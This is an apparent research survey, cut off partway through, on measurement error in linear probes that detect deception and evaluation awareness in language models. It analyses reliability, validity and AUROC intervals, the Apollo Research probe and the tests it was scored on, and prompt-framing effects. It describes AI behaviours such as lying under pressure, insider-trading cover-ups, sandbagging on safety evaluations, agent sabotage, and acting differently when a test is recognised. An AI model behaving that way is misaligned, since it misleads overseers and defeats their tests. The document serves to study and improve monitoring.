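# Measurement Error in Probe-Based Claims About Deception and Intent in Language Models

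## What a probe measures and what counts as measurement error

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes while it processes text. They use it to try to detect properties that the text itself may not show, such as whether a statement is true, whether an answer is a lie, or whether a prompt comes from a safety test or an ordinary user. The technique goes back to at least 2016, and worries about deception by AI systems have since made it popular, partly because it takes little compute. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Lies* that a linear probe needs one vector multiplication per response and no extra run of the model. A probe also might catch a lie that leaves no trace in the transcript.

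Papers usually sum up a probe's performance in one number, which depends partly on the model and partly on the procedure, though readers tend to take it as a fact about the model alone. Different prompts, labels, layers or classifiers would have given a different number. Psychologists have a similar problem. They can't observe latent traits such as anxiety or intelligence directly, so they infer them from test scores, and over about a century they have worked out how far those inferences can be wrong. Deceptive intent in a language model is a latent trait in the same sense, and much of their theory applies to probes.

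### From activations to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to every vector, partly through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Many probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how models handle cause and effect, explains that this token's vector can draw on all earlier tokens through attention, and that the model computes its next token from it. Other probes, such as those of Al Zami and colleagues, average activations over all the tokens of the response.

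A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the products. The vector of weights is called the direction, and the sum is the score. Researchers usually find the direction by difference of means or by logistic regression. The difference-of-means method subtracts the average activation of known honest answers from the average activation of known lies. It has no learned weights, as *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) notes, and it puts the boundary between the classes halfway between their average scores. Logistic regression adjusts the weights **w** and a constant b until σ(**w**·**a** + b) gives labelled lies a probability near 1 and honest answers a probability near 0, where **a** is the activation and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Some researchers first rescale every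 coordinate of the activation to the same spread, as in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026).

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of several thousand. Honest answers average (1, 1) and lies average (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new answer with activation (3, 2) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. The average honest answer scores 1.4 and the average lie scores 6.4. The boundary is the midpoint, 3.9. The new answer scores slightly below that, so the probe classifies it as honest.

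The usual summary of many such scores is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest answer. If three lies score 3.4, 5 and 6, and three honest answers score 1, 2 and 4, the lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and a lower value means the probe ranks honest answers above lies more often than not. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

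### Decodable, used, intended

An AUROC well above 0.5 shows that someone with access to the activations can recover the label. But a model computes its activations from the input text, so for a given model they cannot contain more information about the label than the text does, and a probe may recover only what simple features of the text would have revealed. Garg (2026) therefore argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a raw probe score has no fixed meaning until someone compares it with what such features predict. Garg reanalysed four influential studies that had found internal representations in language models of the locations of places, the position in a game of Othello, the truth of statements, and user attributes such as age and gender. Some of those conclusions held up, but for others the text alone explained most of the score.

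High probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses the property the probe decodes (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). To establish use, researchers have to change the activation and observe the effect on the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a published truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, while the prompt told the model to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They split the activations into thousands of component features and ranked the features twice, once by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction and once by how strongly the model's choice between True and False responded to it. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Removing features near the top of both rankings changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing an equal number that were near the top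 of only the probe ranking changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features nevertheless changed the probe's reading much more than removing the shared ones did.

A low probe score is also poor evidence that a model does not use a property. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, swapping certain internal positions between images changed the model's count, although probes could recover little about the count from those positions.

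Al Zami and colleagues follow a common definition on which a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, where its belief is whatever it consistently asserts under no pressure to lie. Researchers can test for lying in this sense. Intent to deceive also requires that the model produce the falsehood in order to mislead someone, and neither decoding nor intervention establishes that. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, the model answered falsely because the prompt told it to. Removing the shared features did not make its answers more truthful. Across 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from True to False and 4 from False to True. The features control an output, but the experiment could not determine whether anything in the model amounts to an aim, even though the paper's title uses the phrase "deceptive intent".

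### True scores and random error

Classical test theory, the oldest formal account of measurement in psychology, starts from a single equation, X = T + E. The observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E. de la Torre, Sijtsma and Kreitchmann (2026), in *Revisiting reliability and measurement precision*, define the true score as the average over independent repetitions of the test on the same person, so the errors average zero by construction. The theory takes the errors to be random and unrelated to the true scores, and the variances then add: var(X) = var(T) + var(E). Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores:

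reliability = var(T) / var(X)

The standard error of measurement turns the same information into the units of the score. It is the typical distance between an observed score and the true score behind it:

standard error of measurement = SD(X) × √(1 − reliability)

If a probe's true scores have variance 1 across a set of answers and its errors have variance 3, the observed variance is 4, the reliability is 0.25, and the standard error is 2 × √0.75, or about 1.7. On a more varied set of answers, with true-score variance 9, the same probe's reliability rises to 0.75, although the probe has not improved and its standard error is still 1.7. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes the same problem in a related field, where one language model grades the output of another. There, a reliability coefficient of 0.52 largely reflected the set of responses rather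 than the grader, and a grader with no error would have received the same coefficient.

How much random error a probe has depends on what counts as repeating the measurement. Psychologists can only imagine exact repetitions, since people remember the questions and get tired; the textbook chapter *Reliability* describes the idea as rewinding time between tests. With a language model, researchers can run the same text twice and read the same layer with the same probe, and the scores will be identical apart from tiny numerical differences. By that standard, a probe has almost no random error. But researchers want a score that would hold up with a reworded question, a fresh set of test items or another random seed. Wording, items and seed are facets, meaning choices in how the measurement is made, and variation across those choices is error if the researcher regards them as interchangeable. A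 statement of reliability is incomplete unless it names the facets it covers. Variance can be split over several facets at once, as *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) does for probes of whether a model recognises a test.

Averaging reduces random error, and the Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, gives the amount. If one reading has reliability ρ, the average of k equivalent readings has reliability

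kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If a single reading has a reliability of 0.25, averaging four readings raises it to 0.57, nine to 0.75, and 27 to 0.90. The formula assumes that the readings measure the same thing equally well and that their errors are independent. Probe readings can easily violate the second assumption. Ten neighbouring tokens in one response share the same quirks of the prompt, so averaging over them improves reliability much less than averaging ten independent readings would. Unreliable scores also weaken any correlation computed from them, but this can be corrected for if the reliability is known.

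### Systematic error

Averaging repeated measurements does not remove a consistent error. The term "true score" in test theory is therefore misleading, because a true score includes any error the instrument makes consistently, as *Reliability* warns. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is highly reliable, but its true score is two kilos too high.

Some systematic errors have little or no effect on an AUROC. In simulations of diagnostic tests for infection, *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* found that random error pulled the AUROC toward 0.5, while a constant shift applied to all samples had little or no effect. Such a shift preserves the order of the scores but can change decisions made at a fixed threshold. Al Zami and colleagues describe a probe with this pattern. It ranked one set of lies well, but at a threshold set to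 flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, it flagged none of the lies.

Measurement errors are damaging when they correlate with the label. In one set from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies that models produced themselves, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests had shown that it did know. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues found that checking only whether a reply denied knowledge reached an AUROC of 0.916, without using any activations. A probe that had learned only to detect phrases like "I do not know" would therefore have appeared to detect lies well. The benchmark's own probe, which its developers had trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and read at an earlier layer, scored 0.12.

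Random error cannot produce an AUROC as low as 0.12, because with enough test cases, noise moves the AUROC toward 0.5 but not past it. To score that far below 0.5, a probe must respond consistently to something that was associated with deception in its training data but is associated with honesty in these data. More readings would have made the 0.12 more precise without correcting this error.

The analyst can also introduce systematic error. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of whether activations reveal that a model's solution to a problem is correct, reports the highest AUROC across layers and discloses that it selected the layer using the same scores it reports. The maximum of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so repeating this procedure would not average out the error.

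### Validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the property it is named for. In the classic paper *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argue that the question of validity arises whenever a test is said to measure an attribute that no single operation defines. They imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they failed an exam. That correlation is enough if the test is used only to predict sweating. If a psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other evidence is needed, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. In their example, the test also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and an established anxiety scale (0.68), while its negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims count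 against ambition. The outside standard used to check a test may be no better than the test itself. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rated an easy-going patient as "rigid" partly because the patient had straightened a crooked desk blotter.

An AUROC of 0.95 against a researcher's labels is like the 0.50 correlation with sweaty palms. It is good evidence that the probe predicts the labels, but concluding that the probe measures deceptive intent requires a separate argument. The labels may also track something other than deception. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, adds a stricter condition from later theory, that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in it cause changes in the score. A probe that responds to the wording of a denial fails this condition, however well it ranks the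 lies. Reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient, so a probe can give highly repeatable scores for the wrong property.

### One AUROC, three explanations

Suppose a paper reports that a deception probe reaches an AUROC of 0.76. How strongly does the model represent deception? A simple case shows why the number cannot settle the question. Let the scores of lies and of honest answers each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and let d be the distance between the two averages in units of that spread. Rosner, Tworoger and Qiu (2015), in *Correcting AUC for Measurement Error*, a paper on medical biomarkers, give a formula that in this case reduces to

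AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function behind ordinary tables of the bell curve. With d = 1 the AUROC is 0.76, and with d = 2 it is 0.92.

Random error in a probe's scores widens the distributions for lies and honest answers but leaves their averages in place, so d, the gap between the averages in standard deviations, shrinks. The observed d equals the true d multiplied by the square root of the within-class reliability, which is computed among lies only or among honest answers only. (Pooling the two classes gives a higher figure because the gap between them then counts as true variance.) If a model represents deception strongly, with a true d of 2, and its probe has a reliability of 0.25, the observed d is 2 × √0.25 = 1. If another model represents deception weakly, with a true d of 1, and its probe has no error, the observed d is also 1, and papers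 on both models would report the same AUROC of 0.76.

Repeated readings distinguish these two cases. Averaging four independent readings raises the noisy probe's reliability from 0.25 to 0.57, its d to about 1.5 and its AUROC to about 0.86. More readings would move its AUROC toward 0.92. The other probe's AUROC stays at 0.76 however many readings are averaged, because it has no random error to remove. In *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*, Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding law for clinical measurements, but they checked it only in simulation, not on their patient data.

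A third explanation is that the probe may use the wrong direction, even if the model represents deception strongly and the readings are perfectly repeatable. Statisticians measure this error as an angle after whitening the activations, which means rescaling and rotating them until the spread within each class is the same in every direction. A probe at an angle θ to the best direction reduces d to d × cos θ. At 60 degrees the cosine is one half, so a d of 2 again becomes 1 and the AUROC is again 0.76. Reading the same answers again with the same probe does not reduce this error.

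| What the model represents | What the probe does | AUROC, one reading | AUROC, four readings averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signal (d = 2) | Right direction, reliability 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Weak signal (d = 1) | Right direction, no random error | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Strong signal (d = 2) | 60 degrees off, no random error | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Taking the difference of means, a standard method, can produce a probe about 60 degrees from the best direction. Imagine two independent coordinates, the first with a spread of 1 and the second with a spread of 10. Lying shifts the first by 1.73 and the second by 10. In units of their own spread, the shifts are 1.73 and 1, which together give the best possible probe a d of 2. The difference of means is (1.73, 10), so it points almost entirely along the second coordinate. It is about 59 degrees from the best direction in whitened space and reaches a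 d of 1.03. Rescaling the coordinates first would fix most of this. Logistic regression can in principle find the best direction without rescaling, but activations usually have more dimensions than there are training examples, so many different directions fit the training data equally well.

Whether a probe's tilt counts as systematic or random error depends on how much of the procedure the researcher repeats. If the tilt came from a small training set, each refit on fresh examples would again miss by 60 degrees, but toward a different irrelevant direction. These directions are nearly perpendicular to one another in a space of thousands of dimensions, so averaging the probes partly cancels them. Averaging four such probes, each scaled to the same length, reduces the angle to about 41 degrees and raises the AUROC to 0.86, the same gain as averaging four noisy readings. A tilt caused by wording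 that all the training prompts share would remain no matter how many times the researcher refit the probe on those prompts.

The three deficits can occur together, and in this simple case they multiply, so the observed d is the model's d times the cosine of the angle times the square root of the reliability. A single AUROC determines only the product, not the individual factors. Reliability is the easiest factor to estimate if repeated readings are available. Rosner and colleagues used repeated urine samples from a Swiss study of painkillers and kidney function, with reliabilities of roughly 0.5 to 0.65, to correct an AUROC from 0.589 to 0.618. The correction also widened the 95% interval from 0.537–0.640 to 0.549–0.684. Distinguishing a tilted probe from a weak representation requires other evidence, such as a better-trained probe or a signal planted by the experimenter. Such checks can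 also be wrong. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), one check for unusable reading positions would, on its own, have rejected a position that carried signal in one of the four models studied.

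## The Apollo Research deception probe: how certain is an AUROC above 0.96?

In February 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for distinguishing its deceptive responses from its honest ones. Later work has used bigger probes and far more data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a collection of 163,016 transcripts and reached an AUROC of 0.987 at detecting sabotage by AI agents. But Apollo's probe is still a common baseline. Several groups have rebuilt it, and their attempts help show how uncertain its published scores are.

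### How the probe works

Apollo used two training sets. One consists of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. The other, which most later work uses, pairs each true statement once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) reproduces the default wording, which tells the model to pretend to be an honest (or deceptive) person making statements about the world. The researchers supplied the statement themselves and cut it off early, for example at "The blue whale is the". Up to that point the two versions are identical, and either could still end in a truth or a falsehood, so any difference between their activations must come from the instruction. Apollo interpreted that difference as the model's intent to finish the sentence deceptively.

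The main probe is a logistic regression on rescaled activations from layer 22 of the model's 80. It scores a response by averaging its scores for all the tokens. Apollo also tried difference of means and a probe on component features of the activations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports that logistic regression was best at separating deceptive responses from text unrelated to deception, while the methods did about equally well at separating deceptive from honest responses.

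The tests were much less artificial than the training pairs. In the insider-trading test, the model plays a trading bot that receives a tip it may not legally use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can admit this or lie. Another test covers sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. In the role-playing test, the model plays a character with a reason to lie, such as a student explaining a late assignment to a teacher. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that such role-play counts as strategic deception, since the model may just be following an instruction to play a part. Chughtai also co-wrote the Apollo study.

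The AUROC on the role-playing test was 0.964. Apollo also reported recall, the share of deceptive responses that the probe flags, at a threshold meant to flag only 1% of ordinary responses to everyday instructions. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives that recall as at least 96%.

The probe also sometimes fired on completely honest responses, picked up spurious correlations, and made what Natarajan and colleagues call aggregation errors, which arise from combining many token scores into one. Averaging, for example, can hide a short lie. If five tokens of a 100-token response score 3 and the other 95 score 0, the response averages 0.15 and ranks as less deceptive than an honest response that scores 0.2 throughout.

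### Choices behind the number

The 0.964 AUROC comes from one probe, trained on one set of statements under one pair of instructions, applied at one layer, with scores averaged over tokens in one way, and tested on one sample of responses. Recall also depends on the rule for setting the threshold. Apollo varied the training set, the classifier and the layer, and warned that small changes, such as using a different layer, could change recall substantially. AUROC ranges from 0.96 to 0.999 across test sets, but this range is not a confidence interval and does not show how much any one score would change with a new sample of responses.

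Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different settings to find out which choices matter most, then repeated the exercise on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. On Llama, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0% of the variance in performance, the layer for 5.8%, the set of training statements for 4.5% and token selection for 0.3%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice, much as reliability depends on the spread of true scores. They wrote 57 new instruction pairs, including seven controls about non-deceptive behaviour, but compared only three layers on Gemma. Testing more varied layers would probably have raised the layer's share.

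The 0.3% for token selection is also misleading if it is read as showing that token handling hardly matters, because it reflects only changes in which tokens Natarajan and colleagues averaged. Bajwa and Poesio compared averaging with reading only the last token in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the same classifier and layer, averaging gave an AUROC of 0.706 on role-playing responses, and the last token gave 0.554.

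They suggest that their 0.706 falls short of Apollo's 0.964 because their model is smaller. That may be part of the reason, but the setups also differ in other ways. Their instructions describe an honest or deceptive "AI assistant" instead of a person. They tested on 742 prewritten responses, two for each of 371 scenarios, whereas Apollo's released test data consist of responses generated by the 70B model itself. Rebuilds of the probe also differ in how they cut the end of the training statement. Bajwa and Poesio remove the last five words, Natarajan and colleagues remove the last five tokens, and Cooney and colleagues remove five words and then train only on the last five tokens of what remains. Two papers that refer to "the Apollo probe" may therefore have used different probes.

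### The sampling error of an AUROC

Sampling error is the easiest part of the uncertainty to calculate. An AUROC computed from 50 lies and 50 honest answers compares 2,500 pairs, but those pairs are not independent, because each answer appears in 50 of them. If one honest answer happens to score very high, it loses many comparisons at once. Hanley and McNeil published a formula in 1982 that allows for this. For an AUROC of A, with n₁ lies and n₀ honest answers, the standard error is

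SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀) }

Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen lies both score above one honest answer, and Q₂ is the probability that one lie scores above two honest answers. Hanley and McNeil approximate Q₁ as A/(2 − A) and Q₂ as 2A²/(1 + A).

With A = 0.97 and 50 cases of each kind, Q₁ is 0.9417, Q₂ is 0.9552 and the standard error is 0.018. Treating the 2,500 pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.003, about a fifth as large. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of A, runs from 0.936 to 1.004, although no AUROC can exceed 1.

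The impossible upper limit is less serious than the error in the lower limit, which a symmetric interval tends to put too high. Sampling error is lopsided near the ceiling, since an estimate of 0.97 can be too low by at most 0.03 but too high by much more. One remedy is to calculate the interval on the logit scale, ln(A/(1 − A)), which has no ceiling, and then convert the limits back. The standard error on that scale is SE/(A(1 − A)), here 0.60, and the interval becomes 0.908 to 0.991.

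| Lies / honest answers | AUROC | Standard error | Symmetric 95% interval | Logit 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 10 | 0.97 | 0.041 | 0.890–1.050 | 0.676–0.998 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.97 | 0.018 | 0.936–1.004 | 0.908–0.991 |
| 500 / 500 | 0.97 | 0.006 | 0.959–0.981 | 0.957–0.979 |
| 203 / 84 (Apollo, role-playing) | 0.964 | 0.010 | 0.944–0.984 | 0.938–0.979 |

The last row uses the numbers of deceptive and honest role-playing responses in Apollo's released data. If those responses are independent, sampling error alone leaves the AUROC uncertain by 0.02 or 0.03. An error of that size could easily reverse the ranking of two probes that score 0.96 and 0.97 on separate samples this large, though it could not make a useless probe score 0.964.

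The bootstrap gives a similar result without a formula. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher repeats this, say, 2,000 times, recomputes the AUROC each time, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the values. The limits cannot exceed 1, and they reflect any skew in the scores. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of whether models sound more confident when they deceive, uses 2,000 resamples and resamples the two classes separately where one is much rarer than the other. It omits any AUROC with fewer than ten responses in either class, though the first row of the table suggests that this minimum is very low.

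Intervals from different methods may also reflect different sources of variation. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which tests whether a probe for sycophancy also detects lying, gives Hanley-McNeil intervals for two models and a cross-validation interval for a third. Cross-validation refits the probe on different parts of the data, so its interval includes some variation from training that the Hanley-McNeil formula leaves out.

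All of these methods fail at a perfect score. Bajwa and Poesio report an AUROC of 1.000 with a bootstrap interval of 1.00 to 1.00 for three of their five deception probes, on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. They had set aside a fifth of 306 statements, so each class had only about 61 cases. The bootstrap can only reuse those cases, so if the probe scores every deceptive case above every honest one, every resample also has an AUROC of 1. The Hanley-McNeil standard error is also zero at that score, and the logit is infinite. Only more test cases, or harder ones, would show how close to perfect such a probe is. The 0.999 at the top of Apollo's range calls for similar but milder caution, because it rests on very few misordered pairs.

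### Cases that share a scenario

The calculations so far assume that the test cases are independent. Deception tests often break this assumption because researchers sample several responses from each scenario. If a probe reacts to something in the scenario, such as talk of money, it will make much the same error on all of that scenario's responses.

Suppose the 50 lies come from ten scenarios, five from each, and the 50 honest answers come from ten other scenarios, also five from each. If scores within a scenario correlate at 0.5, the sampling variance of an average score is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be for independent answers, so the 50 lies carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. The AUROC's variance grows by roughly the same factor, which raises its standard error from 0.018 to 0.030 and widens the logit interval from 0.908–0.991 to about 0.81–0.996.

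The bootstrap can account for the dependence between responses from the same scenario if it draws whole scenarios, each with all its responses, instead of single responses. The resulting interval may be wider or narrower, and researchers can't know which until they compute it. In AI Liar, another public test set that Bajwa and Poesio used, each of 27 scenarios supplies one honest and one deceptive example. If a scenario raises both scores equally, it doesn't change which one is higher, and resampling the pairs together can give a narrower interval than resampling the 54 examples separately.

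Hollinsworth and colleagues had a more complicated case because their monitoring tests score each step an agent takes, and one run of the agent, called an episode, contains many steps. They resample whole episodes, and in their experiments on the amount of training data they also repeatedly draw new sets of training examples, so the intervals reflect both sources of variation. Their 700 episodes from SHADE-Arena, a sabotage test, come from only 14 scenarios. To estimate performance on a new scenario, one would also have to resample this small set of scenarios.

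The problem is most extreme in the insider-trading test. Apollo's released data contain 91 deceptive and 80 honest transcripts, but all of them are versions of the same story about a trading bot and an illegal tip. A bootstrap over the 171 transcripts can estimate how the probe would do on more transcripts of that story. It can't estimate how much the probe's performance varies between stories, and adding more transcripts of the same story wouldn't help. Apollo's other test sets offer some evidence about that variation, though whether probes transfer between kinds of deception is a larger question.

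### One false alarm in a hundred

An AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, but someone who monitors a model has to pick one, usually one that rarely flags honest responses. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positive cases at that threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsified reports reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the positive cases at a threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold set to flag 1%.

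A 1% false positive rate depends on the few highest-scoring honest responses, so estimating it requires many honest responses. With the 84 in Apollo's role-playing data, one false positive gives a rate of 1.2%. Bajwa and Poesio decline to report recall at 1% for any test set with fewer than 100 honest examples, but even 100 is hardly enough. If a researcher sets the threshold at the highest of 100 honest scores, the false positive rate on new responses from the same source will average about 1%, with a 95% range of 0.03% to 3.6%. This holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the responses are independent and no two scores tie. With 1,000 honest responses and a threshold at the tenth highest score, the range narrows to between 0.5% and 1.7%.

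Errors in the threshold affect recall. If the probe's scores for lies and honest answers follow two bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 0.97, a threshold with an actual false positive rate of 1% gives a recall of 63%. A threshold set from 100 honest responses could give a recall anywhere from 21% to 81%. With 1,000 responses, the range is 53% to 71%. The probe and its AUROC stay the same, so recall varies within each range only because of which honest responses were in the calibration sample.

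Apollo avoided the shortage of honest role-playing responses by setting its threshold on a different kind of text, responses to ordinary instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca. Such text is plentiful, but the 1% then applies only to text like it. An honest answer from a character who has a motive to lie may look much more suspicious to the probe than a recipe does, and the false positive rate on such answers could be well above 1%. (How many false alarms a user would tolerate also depends on how rare lies are.)

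### A threshold rule that differed from its description

When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt Apollo's probe in 2026, they could match the published performance only by setting the threshold as Apollo's released code did, which differed from the method as described. The described method averages the token scores within each calibration response and sets the threshold so that 1% of these averages exceed it. The code pooled the tokens from all the calibration responses and took the 99th percentile of their individual scores. With the threshold set as described, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

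The pooled rule can give a lower threshold, and so a higher recall, because it gives long responses more weight. This is surprising, since single tokens usually vary more than averages, which would tend to raise the pooled threshold. For example, a dataset might contain 98 long responses of 500 tokens each, with token scores mostly below 1, and two short responses of ten tokens that score 5 throughout. The short responses contribute only 20 of the 49,020 tokens, too few to affect the 99th percentile, so the pooled threshold stays near 1 and flags both of them. A threshold that flags no more than 1% of the responses has to be about 5, so it would miss a deceptive response averaging 3 that the pooled threshold catches. This may have happened with the Alpaca responses, although Cooney and colleagues do not explain the change. Whatever the cause, if the pooled threshold was the lower of the two,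 the original recall came with a false positive rate above the stated 1%.

Sampling error is small compared with the 23-point discrepancy. If the 73.2% came from 203 deceptive responses, as in Apollo's release, its 95% Wilson interval would be about 67% to 79%, well below the original 96%. An interval around the 96% would not have revealed the problem, because every bootstrap sample would have used the same rule. Cooney and colleagues found this systematic error by comparing the code with the text. It does not affect the AUROC of 0.964, which does not involve a threshold.

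### Probes trained on a handful of lies

The intervals for a finished probe also leave out how much the result depends on which examples it was trained on. Apollo could make as many contrasting pairs as it liked, but anyone who wants to train on real misbehaviour may have only a few cases. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positive examples. Heimersheim also co-wrote the Apollo study. One task was to detect spam from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and the other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct under pressure to lie. They repeated the training with ten random seeds, which changed how the examples were split, and tested each probe on equal numbers of positive and negative cases.

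Adding many negative examples helped when positives were scarce. Compared with training on equal numbers of each, using 1,750 ordinary emails raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 for the five best types of probe, and using 340 honest answers raised it by 0.055 on the honesty task. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were only 0.000 and 0.007, respectively. When the spam probes were tested on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate by 3.1 percentage points. All these results come from a single layer per model.

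"Reliable" in the paper's title means that the probes detect the target well on average, which is different from reliability as psychologists define it. A good average can hide large differences between probes trained on different small sets of examples. Even if every seed gave nearly the same AUROC, the probes might disagree about individual answers. In the earlier example, the signal is strong, but small training sets tilt the probes 60 degrees away from it in different directions. Every probe has an AUROC of 0.76, yet among lies alone, or among honest answers alone, the scores of any two probes correlate at only cos²(60°), or 0.25, so they would often flag different answers. To measure reliability in the psychologists' sense, researchers would have to score the same answers with probes trained on different small sets and report how well the scores agree.

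## Evaluation-awareness probes: how much of the score belongs to the model?

Developers learn little from a safety test if the model recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and look for it in activations because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal representations of its model Claude Sonnet 5 appeared largely to distinguish evaluations from real use.

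Two studies disagree about whether larger models are more aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that awareness rises predictably with size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) measured 11 models and found no such pattern. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest, and in the Qwen2.5 family it rose and fell. Both studies computed a direction as a difference of means over about 200 synthetic multiple-choice questions, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", and tested it on the same 400 prompts, half labelled as tests and half as ordinary use.

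Valentin Noël suspected that the prompt wording used to derive an evaluation-awareness probe's direction matters more than the model. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (August 2026), Noël changed only that wording and measured how much the scores moved.

### Thirty-six directions for one property

Noël wrote six evaluation framings, such as a trial monitored by an oversight team, and six deployment framings, which describe ordinary use, such as a private chat. For each of the 36 pairs of an evaluation and a deployment framing, Noël computed a direction by subtracting the average activation under the deployment framing from the average under the evaluation framing. Every framing contained the same task texts, byte for byte, so two directions for the same model can differ only because of the framings.

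Noël then scored the 400 prompts along each direction and computed an AUROC at every layer. The statistic, which follows the earlier studies, is the largest distance from 0.5 at any layer:

score = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

If three layers had AUROCs of 0.46, 0.55 and 0.38, the score would be 0.12, the third layer's distance from 0.5, even though that layer ranks the prompts the wrong way round. Ignoring the sign has some justification, because Manek builds the direction from one token but averages the scores over all the prompt's tokens, and warns that the sign then has no clear meaning. But a score that ignores the sign and takes the best layer will be above zero even for a useless direction.

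The main analysis covers four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives their scores for three pairs that share one evaluation framing, the monitored trial. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a live task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
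| Production service answering an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who had written only the first pair would have concluded that awareness rises with model size, while one who had written only the third would have concluded that it falls.

### Dividing the variance

Generalizability theory deals with measurements like these, which depend on several choices at once. Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in 1972. Classical test theory puts all random error into a single term, whereas generalizability theory divides it by source. Huebner and Lucht explain the vocabulary in *Generalizability Theory in R* (2019). The objects of measurement are whatever the researcher wants to compare, usually people. In a crossed design, the researcher measures every object under every condition of every facet. If the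 facet is test questions, for example, every person answers every question.

In Noël's study, the models are the objects of measurement, and the framing pairs and items are the facets. Noël divided the items into four blocks, so each model has 36 × 4 = 144 scores.

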